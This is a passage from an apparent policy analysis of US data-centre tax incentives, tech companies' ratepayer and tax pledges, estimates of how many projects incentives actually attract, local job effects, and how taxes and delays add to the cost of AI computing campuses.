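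The promises become enforceable when someone writes them into a contract, tariff or law. Missouri already had such a law, passed in 2025, and Google's commitment to pay for its power and any infrastructure it makes necessary in the state is "in accordance with" it, according to *Missouri Secures $15 Billion Investment* (Missouri Governor's Office). In July, members of Congress were also trying to put similar protections into federal law, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026). A town could make Microsoft's tax promise enforceable by including it in a development agreement that covers any building Microsoft uses, whoever owns it.

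### What companies did afterwards

Microsoft has the best record on local tax. It cancelled its tax abatements in Georgia and asked for no property tax break on its data centre in Granger, Indiana.

Google's record is mixed. In June 2026, commissioners in Montgomery County, Missouri, voted 3–0 for a tax break on its $15 billion campus (Shiner, 2026, *Montgomery County Commission approves tax breaks for Google's data center*). The plan waives 70 percent of the tax on equipment but none on land and buildings, and Google pays $10 million a year for 20 years (News From The States, *Google data center plan raises tax transparency questions*). If equipment and buildings would otherwise owe equal amounts, the waiver cuts the total bill by 35 percent before counting the annual payments. Google could make the same deal today and still keep its promise to pay full real property tax, because the waiver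 applies only to equipment.

Google gave up its tax break in Hermantown in October. It also said it would not seek new incentives for a data centre it is rebuilding in The Dalles, Oregon (Columbia Community Connection's *Google says new 77,000-square-foot data center will receive no new tax incentives*). But it is keeping an older agreement there, under which it will pay about 60 percent of the normal property tax on its next new building (Columbia Community Connection's *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally*).

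The companies that made no promise on property tax continued to accept tax breaks. Four months after Oracle signed the White House pledge, it won the $1.76 billion abatement in Saline Township for a campus that OpenAI will use. Meta's expansion in Louisiana comes with a property tax reduction of up to 80 percent. Amazon has declined to reopen its Indiana deal. State funds also continue to support its data centres in Mississippi, according to the Mississippi Governor's Office. None of this breaks the pledge, which covers only electricity and local investment.

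Louisiana is also an early test of the electricity promises. The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) cites Meta's agreement to pay all the costs of connecting its Richland Parish data centre. Paying for connection is a smaller commitment than paying the full cost of energy and infrastructure. Under Meta's $331 million settlement in December, other customers would still pay part of the cost of avoiding a power shortage that the company's demand helped cause.

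### Developers who build for the same companies

Independent developers still seek tax breaks, partly because these help them find tenants. In November 2025 one told Nevada officials that abatements made its project "significantly more competitive and appealing for securing a tenant", according to the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *PR TX 1 LLC Board Packet* (2025). It asked for ten years of relief from sales and equipment taxes. In Indianapolis, DC Blox sought a tax break and Sabey won an even larger one. Tenants would have received 82 percent of the savings from DC Blox's break, so a technology company that rents can benefit from a tax break without asking for it.

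Many of these developers have signed the White House pledge, including DC Blox, EdgeConnex, Vantage and Prologis. Prologis won a 15-year abatement in Trenton, Ohio, in July. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, has also signed. In April Haskell County, Texas, created a zone in which it could abate taxes for a Crusoe project. In July Texas registered a data centre for its sales tax exemption. Aligned owns the data centre, and Lambda, an AI cloud company, will use it. Both companies had signed the pledge by November.

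It is harder to show that developers are now winning local tax breaks for buildings that Microsoft or Google will rent. The Union City deal is the clearest example, but it predates Microsoft's promise, and developers often ask for abatements before they name a tenant. But local tax breaks remain common. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, counted 53 agreements covering 34 data centres in November. About half had no job requirements.

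### Why the companies made these promises

Local opposition best explains the timing of the pledges. Levy and Huamani report that companies had known since autumn 2025 that the opposition was becoming a serious problem. Microsoft wrote that asking the public to help pay for AI's electricity would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic". CoStar News (2026) reports that Microsoft's plan also followed Trump's call for technology companies to cover higher utility rates. Boak (2026) reports in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that the president later described the White House pledge as "PR help". Several of the larger promises, including Amazon's, came in the weeks before the midterm elections.

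The companies also have a financial reason to win approval sooner. Suppose a company gives up a tax break of $4 million a year for 20 years, which is worth $42 million today at a discount rate of 7 percent. If each month of delay costs the company $10 million, giving up the tax break saves money as long as it brings approval just over four months sooner.

There is little evidence yet that the promises speed up approvals. Hermantown's council approved Google's project about two weeks after the company dropped its tax request, but Google had made other concessions. St. Joseph County's council voted to begin banning new hyperscale data centres even though Microsoft was paying full property tax there. Sam Burleigh, who campaigns against a possible Amazon-backed project in Pennsylvania, called the company's commitments "propaganda". Higher tax payments may not change the minds of people who object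 to noise, water use or the loss of farmland.

Companies have taken on some of the costs. Microsoft will pay more tax in Georgia, and Meta has agreed to pay more for power in Louisiana. The pledges explain Microsoft's change better than Meta's, since nobody could force Microsoft to give up its tax abatements, while Meta agreed to pay during a regulatory case. In Missouri, Google and Amazon promised to pay power costs that state law was already meant to keep off other customers' bills.

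## Whether incentives decide where data centres are built

Microsoft is building in Indiana without a local tax break, so at least some data centres will come even when paying full local taxes. A government that has granted many breaks needs to know how many of its projects would have come anyway. Estimates of the but-for share, the proportion of data centres that would not have come without a break, run from about 30 to 90 percent.

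### What the but-for share does to the cost

A simple way to price a tax break is to divide its total cost by the number of projects it attracted:

Cost per induced project = C ÷ (N × b)

Here C is the total tax waived, N is the number of projects that received the break, and b is the but-for share. If N counts jobs instead of projects, the formula gives the cost per induced job. In the earlier example, a state waives $60 million for each of ten data centres. If each has 50 permanent jobs, the costs are:

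| But-for share | Projects induced | Cost per induced project | Cost per induced job | Tax actually lost per induced job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 | $600 million | $12 million | $10.8 million |
| 30 percent | 3 | $200 million | $4 million | $2.8 million |
| 90 percent | 9 | $67 million | $1.3 million | $0.13 million |

The last column leaves out the tax on the induced projects, which the state could never have collected. That column depends even more heavily on the but-for share.

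The state also collects other taxes from the projects it attracts. If it waives s on each project and collects r in other taxes, after paying for services, the break adds to its revenue when:

b × r > (1 − b) × s, or b > s ÷ (s + r)

A tax break increases revenue only if enough of the data centres that receive it would not have been built there otherwise. That share must exceed 80 percent for a state that waives $60 million and collects $15 million, but only 20 percent for a county that waives $15 million and collects $60 million.

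### The published estimates

| Estimate | But-for share | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik, 2018 | 2 to 25 percent | Business incentives in general | Review of 34 earlier estimates |
| University of Georgia, 2025 | 30 percent | Georgia's sales tax exemption | Assumption in an economic model |
| JLARC, 2019 | Up to 90 percent | Virginia's sales tax exemption | Size of the exemption relative to operating costs |

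Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute, a research centre in Michigan, reviewed estimates with a median of 12.7 percent, and the least biased studies clustered near 3.4 percent. These figures come from *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft by a summer intern at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER). Data centres may well respond more to a sales tax exemption than most businesses do, because they spend a much larger share of their money on taxable equipment.

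In Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), researchers at the University of Georgia estimate that the state gave up $474.2 million of sales tax in fiscal 2025. Assuming a 30 percent share, they credit the exemption with $41.5 million of other state tax. The other taxes from all the exempt data centres would then be about $138 million, which makes it possible to test different shares:

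| But-for share | Sales tax lost on projects that would have come anyway | Other tax gained from induced projects | Net effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $427 million | $14 million | −$413 million |
| 30 percent | $332 million | $42 million | −$290 million |
| 90 percent | $47 million | $125 million | +$77 million |

Georgia breaks even at about 77 percent, close to the 80 percent that Virginia needs. The evaluation's headline return is 4 cents for each dollar waived, although dividing $41.5 million by $474.2 million gives nearly 9 cents. The researchers may have subtracted the tax that other uses of the money would have generated.

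They also had to correct their job figures. They first credited the exemption with 5,471 jobs from running data centres, then cut this to 1,641 in a revision five weeks later, according to the property firm Kidder Mathews. The new figure is almost exactly 30 percent of the old one. They had probably counted every operations job at Georgia's data centres at first, including those at sites that would have opened without the exemption.

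### How JLARC arrived at 90 percent

The widely quoted 90 percent comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), which gives the share as "up to 90 percent". Virginia's exemption saved data centres about $400 million from fiscal 2010 to 2017. JLARC's consultants at the University of Virginia calculated that this equalled 21 percent of the data centres' estimated operating costs over 20 years. They then looked up that percentage on a scale that Bartik had developed from incentives across the country. The lowest estimates and the highest one therefore both rely on Bartik's research.

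The scale probably gives too high a figure for data centres. If $400 million is 21 percent of operating costs, those costs are only $1.9 billion. But investment in the same data centres had reached about $11.6 billion by 2017, so the operating costs must leave out most of the spending on buildings and servers. The saving is about 3 percent of investment and operating costs combined, so leaving out that spending makes the tax break look about seven times as large. The omission would matter little for a business that spends mainly on wages and materials.

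JLARC warned that the method did not account for other reasons for choosing a site and that executives' motives were "impossible to verify". It also interviewed data-centre companies, all of which said the exemption had decided their choice between sites with similar costs. The companies had an interest in saying so, and their claim is still narrower than the 90 percent estimate, because it covers only sites with similar costs and many sites have no close rival. Northern Virginia, for example, had fibre-optic networks and government customers that few places could match.

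JLARC nevertheless used the full 90 percent to estimate that the exemption had added 7,665 jobs a year. At 30 percent, the same model would give about 2,555. Others then reused the 90 percent figure without adding evidence for it. George Mason University, Old Dominion University and Virginia Tech repeated it in *Examining the impacts of Virginia's data center industry and site location criteria* (2022), which the state's development agency had commissioned, and an earlier evaluation of Georgia's exemption adopted it outright.

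JLARC's 2024 study called the exemption a significant factor in the industry's growth, according to VACo, the association of Virginia's counties. That is more cautious than the 90 percent figure. The study also found that the industry supports about 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, but that total includes jobs at data centres that would have come without the exemption. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a university policy brief, calls jobs "the most misused number in the debate".

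### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is real, because the share of investment that would not have happened without the tax break varies by project and over time. By 2017, colocation companies and their tenants accounted for 69 percent of the investment under Virginia's exemption. A colocation tenant can rent space in another state fairly easily. Hyperscale companies now build much more, and they need sites with hundreds of megawatts of power. Such sites are scarce, so a company that has found one is less likely to give it up over taxes.

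The share also depends on what other states offer. If 37 others exempt servers, a state that taxes them may lose projects that would have stayed if every state taxed them.

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce forecast that data-centre investment would fall 35 percent without the state's exemption. The Chamber wanted to keep the exemption, so it had little reason to choose a low number. Its forecast is close to Georgia's 30 percent and far below the break-even points in Georgia and Virginia. Nobody has directly measured the share of investment that depends on exemptions, but about a third is a better guess than 90 percent for a large state today. At that level, the exemptions lose money for state budgets, though local governments may still gain.

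### Hyperscale and colocation projects

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimates that state incentives equal about 2 percent of private construction spending in the median hyperscale county and 62 percent in the median colocation county. The paper concludes that power and fibre matter most to hyperscale companies, while incentives may matter more to colocation companies.

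The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Bahar and Wright allocated the yearly cost of incentives in each of ten states across the counties in their study and added up ten years of that cost at a 3 percent discount rate. They compared the result with the cost of the buildings, which they put at $1,500 per square foot.

If a state's incentives cost $150 million a year and the researchers divide that equally among five counties, each county's share is worth $256 million over ten years. That is 2 percent of the $12 billion construction bill in a county with 8 million square feet of hyperscale data centres, but 62 percent of the $413 million bill in a county with 275,000 square feet of colocation space. Dividing the incentives equally would therefore produce this whole contrast even if the state gave both kinds of company identical terms.

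A real sales tax exemption is unlikely to reach 62 percent of a building's cost. At a tax rate of 7.5 percent, companies would have to buy equipment worth more than eight times that cost in ten years. The study also excludes established hubs such as northern Virginia. If it allocated all of Virginia's $732 million to the remaining counties, it assigned them tax breaks that companies had mostly used elsewhere.

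Bahar and Wright acknowledge that they can't tell whether subsidised projects would have gone elsewhere without the subsidy. But in an article for the trade magazine Site Selection, they describe hyperscale campuses as largely "investments that would have happened anyway". That may be true, but a 2 percent saving doesn't prove it, because on a $10 billion campus that is $200 million, enough to decide between two equally good sites.

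### What data centres do for local employment

Bahar and Wright's research is mainly about jobs, and their findings have changed a great deal. In the May 2026 version of the paper, they studied 93 counties that received their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. They compared each county with a weighted average of counties without a large data centre, choosing the weights so that past employment followed the same path. They attributed any later gap in employment to the data centre. After six years, private employment was 4.2 percent higher than in the comparison group, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

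This method, called synthetic control, works only if the comparison counties and the data centre counties would have grown at the same rate without the data centres. Even after weighting, the counties that later received data centres grew 13.6 percent from 2003 to 2007, compared with 10.3 percent for the comparison counties.

By August the researchers had improved their comparison by setting places where companies built data centres against the sites of 52 projects that companies had announced and then cancelled. Companies had wanted both kinds of site, so the two groups should have had similar power, land and growth prospects. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* now reports a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, replacing Brookings' earlier estimate of 2,000 to 4,000.

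Employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over the first decade. Employment in telecommunications rose by 43 percent, with gains in hyperscale counties but not in colocation counties. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. The job total seems to cover only those two industries, so it probably leaves out construction workers. The 52 cancelled projects are also a small group, and some may have failed because of local problems that would have slowed hiring anyway.

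Other researchers find larger effects. Yue and Zeng, writing in *Fortune* (2026), compared changes in counties that got their first data centre with changes in similar counties that had none. They found that employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and about 3.5 percent in the long run, mostly in metropolitan counties that already had contractors and skilled workers. Spillovers in less populous counties were negligible. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also find lasting gains in employment, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. However, an earlier study of Texas counties by the economist Michael Hicks found no measurable effect on total employment.

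The comparison with cancelled projects deserves the most weight, because companies choose places that are already growing, which the other methods have to correct for indirectly. A rural county would be unwise to count on more than a few hundred permanent jobs.

Georgia's evaluation puts the cost of its data centre tax exemption at $42,646 per job. The researchers divided the net cost of $432.7 million by 10,146 jobs, but 84 percent of those were construction jobs. Dividing by the 1,641 operations jobs alone gives about $264,000 per job for a single year's exemption.

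Hill calculates some much higher costs, but these are scenarios rather than findings. They start from an average of $1.95 million per promised job across eleven large data-centre deals that Good Jobs First compiled in 2016. If incentives induced 12 percent of the jobs, the cost would be about $16 million per induced job. At 30 percent it would be $6.5 million, and at JLARC's 90 percent it would be $2.2 million. Hill also says that Illinois spent $5.4 billion to support 339 jobs, "about $1.4 million each", but dividing the first figure by the second gives about $16 million each, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.

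Bartik estimates that typical business incentives cost about $200,000 for each job they induce. Services such as training and infrastructure cost about a third as much per job, which suggests that a government seeking jobs would do better to spend on those.

### What local governments collect in Georgia

Local governments can gain revenue at a much lower but-for share, because many waive only part of the property tax. The University of Georgia researchers averaged four campuses near Atlanta into one representative project worth more than $2 billion. It would owe $33.6 million in property tax, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million and collect $27.8 million. They would collect about 4.8 times what they waive, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?*. Before counting the cost of services, such a tax break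 pays for itself under the formula above if more than about 18 percent of projects need it.

Actual projects can do much worse than the average:

| Project | Expected local tax | Tax waived | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative project, one year | $27.8 million | $5.9 million | 4.8 |
| Microsoft's building in Union City | $198 million | $75 million | 2.6 |
| Edged campus in Atlanta, ten years | $65 million | $32 million | 2.0 |

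In St. Joseph County, Indiana, Amazon pays about a fifth of the tax it would otherwise owe, or about 25 cents for every dollar forgiven. For tax breaks this generous to break even on revenue, roughly 80 percent of the projects that receive them must be ones that the county would not have got without them.

The forecasts also depend on how assessors value the buildings. Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, values DataBank's 200,000-square-foot data centre at $16 million, although the company paid $10.9 million for the site before building anything. The county values QTS's four-building campus at about $223 million, while QTS calls it a multibillion-dollar investment. Part of the difference may be equipment, which assessors value separately. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, says appraisers ignore the values developers give when they apply for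 tax breaks. The county's chief appraiser, Roderick Conley, replies that its assessments meet state standards.

If assessors valued the representative project at half its expected value, the tax waived and the tax collected would both halve. The ratio would stay at 4.8, but local governments would lose $13.9 million a year. Values could also fall as buildings age. Lynn McKee, who directs Georgia State University's commercial real estate programme, says nobody knows what a data centre built to today's standards will be worth in five or ten years.

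### If the exemption is ordinary tax policy

If Walczak is right that states should exempt servers from sales tax just as they exempt factory machinery, the exemption is justified whether or not it attracts data centres.

A tax on servers can raise the price of goods that are exempt from sales tax, as food is in most states. Supermarkets use data centres to process payments, track stock and run payroll, and farms and food manufacturers use them too. If each data centre pays tax on its servers, some of that cost ends up in food prices. A tax on equipment also puts a state's own producers at a disadvantage, whereas a tax on final sales applies equally to goods from anywhere.

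These are good reasons to want a better sales tax, but they don't show how a state should use limited money. Walczak acknowledges that every state still taxes some business purchases. A legislature could also reduce the tax hidden in prices by spending the same sum on exempting those purchases or cutting the general rate. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First objects that governments should use incentives to encourage investments companies would otherwise find too risky, and that data centres are already growing very quickly.

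The but-for share matters even to this argument, because a tax on servers would drive away investment and raise little money if the share is high, but would raise a lot and move few data centres if it is low. In the second case, customers would still pay some of the tax in higher prices. Walczak points out that Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina before Virginia introduced its exemption. Google chose North Carolina for a $750 million data centre in 2007, and Apple chose it for a $1 billion one in 2009. Virginia's industry grew quickly after the exemption, but cloud computing was also taking off, and JLARC called the timing only suggestive.

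### Neighbouring counties and the national total

A tax break can determine which county gets a data centre without increasing the number built in the country. Suppose a company will build in one of two neighbouring counties, A and B, which have equally good power and fibre connections. The company would pay $100 million in property tax over the data centre's life, and each county can offer to waive 40 percent. If both counties offer the same terms, the company is equally likely to choose either.

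| | B offers no break | B waives 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A offers no break | $50 million each, on average | A gets nothing, B gets $60 million |
| A waives 40 percent | A gets $60 million, B gets nothing | $30 million each, on average |

Each county expects more revenue if it offers the break, whatever the other does. If both offer it, they give up $40 million between them and the company builds the same data centre it would have built anyway. Officials in the winning county can truthfully say they would have lost the project without the break, so the but-for share is 100 percent for that county, even though it is zero for the two counties together.

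States face the same problem. Hill cites Chirinko and Wilson (2008), who found that state investment incentives mostly move activity across state lines. Slattery (2025) estimated that competition between states had transferred about $40 billion to companies in return for about $13 billion of gains. The gains arise because a state that would benefit more from a project can bid more for it. A tax break can increase the country's total computing capacity only if it makes computing cheap enough for companies to build more.

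States that end their exemptions together risk losing fewer projects than one that acts alone, because fewer exemptions are available elsewhere. All four of Indiana's neighbours have moved against exemptions, which makes it safer for Indiana to end its own but also makes its exemption more effective at attracting projects if the state keeps it.

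## What taxes and infrastructure charges add to the cost of AI computing

If many states end their exemptions together, companies can no longer avoid the tax just by moving to the next state, and the cost of AI computing rises modestly. A 6 percent sales tax on servers adds about 4.5 percent to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus, and Virginia's electricity tax adds less than 1 percent. Opening three or four months late costs a company about as much as the sales tax on its first set of servers.

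### The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt campus

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a new AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for servers and networking gear, and $14 billion is for everything else, including land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

To compare these sums with yearly taxes, each price has to become a yearly cost that includes financing. For something that costs P and lasts n years, at a discount rate of r, the yearly cost is:

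P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Epoch AI's cost model converts purchase prices into yearly costs by multiplying the price of servers by 0.24 and the price of the facility by 0.13. The first factor is close to the yearly payment on a five-year loan at 7 percent. Epoch AI also assumes that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to the servers' consumption, and that the campus runs at 71 percent of capacity on average. With that overhead and average load, the campus uses 7.1 terawatt-hours a year.

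| Part of the campus | Price | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $30 billion | $7.20 billion | 75 percent |
| Land, buildings, cooling and power equipment | $14 billion | $1.82 billion | 19 percent |
| Electricity | | $0.59 billion | 6 percent |
| Total | $44 billion | $9.61 billion | |

This total leaves out repairs, staff and water. Epoch AI's newer model includes them but still totals only $8.5 billion, presumably because it uses a lower price for hardware. The model also sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt the equipment, so at least one standard estimate of the cost of AI computing already includes the tax break.

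### What each charge adds

The equipment tax below applies a 4 percent rate to values from Loudoun County's assessment schedule, as in the earlier illustration. The grid works are hypothetical and are assumed to cost the same per megawatt as the shared lines in the Ohio example. The community payments match Meta's pledge of $1 billion for roads, water and sewers at a five-gigawatt campus in Louisiana.

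| Charge | Basis | Yearly cost | Addition to the campus's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on servers | 6 percent of $30 billion, at each purchase | $432 million | 4.5 percent |
| Annual equipment tax | $1.8 billion over five years | $370 million | 3.9 percent |
| Virginia's electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $78 million | 0.8 percent |
| Grid works | $800 million at the start | $104 million | 1.1 percent |
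| Community payments | $200 million at the start | $26 million | 0.3 percent |

All five taxes and charges together would add about $1 billion a year, or 10.5 percent, to the cost. Few places impose them all. A company in Loudoun County pays the equipment tax and the electricity tax but no sales tax on servers.

A campus that drew a steady gigawatt all year would owe Virginia $96 million. The tax raises the price of power in this model by 13 percent, but the campus's total cost barely changes because power is a small part of it. Real tax abatements are similarly small compared with total cost. Oracle's abatement in Saline Township averages $147 million a year for 1.4 gigawatts, or $105 million per gigawatt, which is about 1 percent of the modelled campus's yearly cost.

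Power stations would cost more than power lines. At the price of Entergy's second set of gas plants, enough capacity for this campus would cost about $2.8 billion, or $362 million a year. Only part of that would be an extra cost, because ordinary electricity prices already cover some of the cost of power stations.

### How server life and price change the answer

The price of servers is the least certain number in the model. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that a whole gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $35 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia estimated $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The manufacturer Foxconn puts the cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of servers at up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

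The table varies one assumption at a time. The low-cost case uses Bernstein's split between computing hardware and physical infrastructure, and the high-cost case assumes that servers account for $45 billion of a $60 billion campus.

| Case | Yearly cost of campus | Sales tax | Equipment tax | Electricity tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers last three years | $13.8 billion | 5.0 percent | 3.5 percent | 0.6 percent |
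| Main case | $9.6 billion | 4.5 percent | 3.9 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Servers last seven years | $8.0 billion | 4.2 percent | 3.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Servers cost $20 billion | $7.4 billion | 3.9 percent | 3.4 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Servers cost $45 billion | $13.3 billion | 4.9 percent | 4.2 percent | 0.6 percent |

The sales tax costs $290 million a year with cheap servers and $686 million if the main case's servers last only three years. But its share of the total cost stays between 4 and 5 percent, because the tax rises and falls with the cost of the servers, the largest part of the total. A 6 percent tax on servers can't add more than 6 percent to the cost of the campus.

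### What a month of delay costs

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They found that delay costs more than any other change they tested in taxes, tariffs or power prices:

| Change | Loss for 100 megawatts |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
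| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

A month's delay to a one-gigawatt campus would cost between $450 million and $590 million, depending on whether the estimate is scaled from the one-year or the three-month figure. The campus would earn nearly $2 billion a month at the model's computing prices, but the loss is smaller because most of that revenue is postponed, not lost. If the company had already bought servers that were standing idle, financing and wear would cost it about $750 million a month.

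Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the tax incentives are worth $3.4 billion, which is close to the result from the model above. At their 6 percent discount rate, the model's sales tax of $432 million a year is worth $3.6 billion over twelve years.

| Charge on a one-gigawatt campus | Amount | Delay that costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| Typical state tax incentives for 12 years | $3.4 billion | 6 to 7½ months |
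| Sales tax on the first servers | $1.8 billion | 3 to 4 months |
| Grid works | $800 million | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Community payments | $200 million | 10 to 14 days |
| Virginia's electricity tax for two years | $156 million | 8 to 11 days |

These figures support the claim that companies will pay for speed, as long as the payment brings the opening forward. Google's campus in Hermantown, for example, will cost nearly $2 billion. Even if that sum includes all the servers, each month of delay would cost Google at least $20 million, and the council approved the campus almost six months after first postponing its vote. The tax break that Google gave up was worth at most about $42 million up front, so Google would have done better to drop it in May.

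A company's threat to leave if it loses its tax break is most believable when it has another site with power ready, and such sites are scarce. If a company had two sites that could open on the same day, choosing the one without sales tax would save it $1.8 billion on its first servers, and more each time it replaced them. But most of that saving would disappear if the untaxed site opened four months later.

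The cost of delay also depends on the AI boom. In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more revenue makes a data centre about 8.5 percent more valuable, so 20 percent less would presumably cut its value by about a third. If the price of computing fell, waiting would cost less while the sales tax bill stayed the same, so tax breaks would matter more when companies choose a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates. They still advise governments to offer faster reviews instead of subsidies, and suggest reserving those reviews for companies that make commitments such as paying taxes or investing in the grid.

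### Who pays in the end

A technology company that owns its campus pays these charges first. It can raise its prices only if its competitors' costs also rise or its customers can't switch to another provider. A tax in one state has little effect on the national price of cloud computing, so the company mostly bears that tax itself. If every state taxed servers, customers would eventually pay much of the tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that renting one of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs $10 an hour. At that price, the whole sales tax comes to about 18 cents an hour. While computing is scarce, though, customers already pay as much as they are willing to, so a tax is more likely to reduce profits than to raise prices.

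Developers who know about higher charges before they buy a site will offer less for it, so landowners can bear some of the cost, but not much. In Port Washington, Vantage's purchases were expected to add about $110 million to the recorded value of the land. If the sellers had given up that whole gain, it would have covered only about a quarter of one year's sales tax on a gigawatt of servers, or a little over half of the $200 million community payment. This is one reason local governments might do better to announce such payments before developers start buying land.

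Colocation tenants usually bring their own servers, as McKinsey assumes in its cost comparison, so they would pay the sales tax on them. The owner would pay for grid works, community payments and, if it holds the electricity account, Virginia's tax. These three charges add only 2 percent to the cost of the whole campus, but they add nearly 9 percent to the owner's share of it:

($78 million + $104 million + $26 million) ÷ ($1.82 billion + $0.59 billion) = 8.6 percent

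Tenants pay the taxes if their lease passes them through, but if the lease fixes the price of power, the owner bears the added cost until it expires.

Smaller AI companies pay more for the same charge because they borrow at higher rates. On $1 billion of servers, a 6 percent sales tax is $60 million, due before the servers have earned anything. Spread over five years, it costs $14.6 million a year for a company that finances itself at 7 percent and $16.6 million for one that pays 12 percent. AEP Ohio's collateral rules add to the difference because they will usually exempt Amazon or Google but not a start-up. Delay is also riskier for companies that depend on loans, because interest builds up while they wait and lenders may renegotiate or withdraw.

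### Projects that opponents blocked or delayed

Local opposition has become a large source of delay. It blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune (2026) from Miquel Vila, who runs the tracking project Data Center Watch. Developers cancelled six projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in those three months.

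These totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and the dollar values are what developers said they would spend. Opposition is only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, though companies had added a record amount of capacity in 2025.

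*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) is the most detailed study of when opponents succeed. It matches 2,191 projects with 603 local moratoriums and other restrictions in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 534 of these in 2026. They were most likely to act within six months of a project's announcement.

| Projects | Number | Construction started by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
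| County restricted data centres within six months of the announcement | 110 | 16 percent |
| All others | 788 | 47 percent |

Timing probably explains most of this gap. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so few would have broken ground by October anyway. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and allowed for their size, the gap shrank to 8 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Many restrictions also spare projects already under review. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications in March but let two projects already in the permit process continue. The study therefore doesn't show that an early moratorium usually stops a data centre.

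Among the study's 110 projects, construction had started on 1 of the 39 in counties that acted before any recorded protest, and on 17 of the 71 in counties where protest came first. Miklian suggests that residents often organise only after a developer has applied for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications is too late to stop the project. That is plausible, but the result depends on which protests the study's sources recorded.

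Local restrictions also weaken a company's threat to build elsewhere, because they leave it fewer counties to go to. Miklian found that 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions had no recorded project, so they had ruled themselves out as sites before any company was known to have asked. The threat also has no force against residents who want the company to leave. On November 3, voters took the restrictive side on all 42 ballot questions in Miklian's study, with median support of 77 percent. CNBC's slightly different list included one win for the industry. Most of the places that held these votes had voted Republican in 2024.

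Nobody has published a count of blocked projects that moved to another site. Some of the cancelled projects may have reappeared under a new name in another county, and others may have been speculative from the start. Ten of the 24 cancellations among Miklian's 110 projects came before the county's restriction, so something other than the restriction must have stopped at least those ten.

### Whether investment moved after states cut their tax breaks

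There is no measurable shift in investment yet. When Ohio paused its exemption in May, business groups and unions warned that the state could lose investment to other states, according to Fortune (2026). Ohio will be a poor test of that warning because Amazon, Google and Meta keep their exemptions for decades. Virginia will be a poor test too, because it kept its sales tax exemption and its new tax adds less than 1 percent to the cost of a campus.

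Virginia's Senate Democrats bet that the industry had fewer places to go than before. Technology companies had long defended their tax breaks by threatening to move, but by June other states were also considering restrictions or moratoriums, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech* reports that New Jersey's legislators moved in August to eliminate the last $250 million of a two-year-old, $500 million tax credit programme for data centres.

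Washington State may provide a better test. It has taxed replacement servers since July, and the governor's office expects the tax to raise $60 million a year. Robinson (2026) reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* that Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the exemption for new data centres as well, which would raise more than $25 million a year. If operators let their Washington sites age and put new servers in other states, the tax on replacements will raise less than forecast. Operators replace their servers every three to six years, so a clear shortfall could take several years to appear.

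Evidence about new campuses will also be slow to arrive. A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, and companies choose and prepare sites well before construction starts, so data centres opening in 2027 will mostly reflect decisions made before the cuts. A useful comparison would track new land purchases and power requests in Ohio and in states that kept their exemptions, counting only companies without an existing agreement.

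### On-site power

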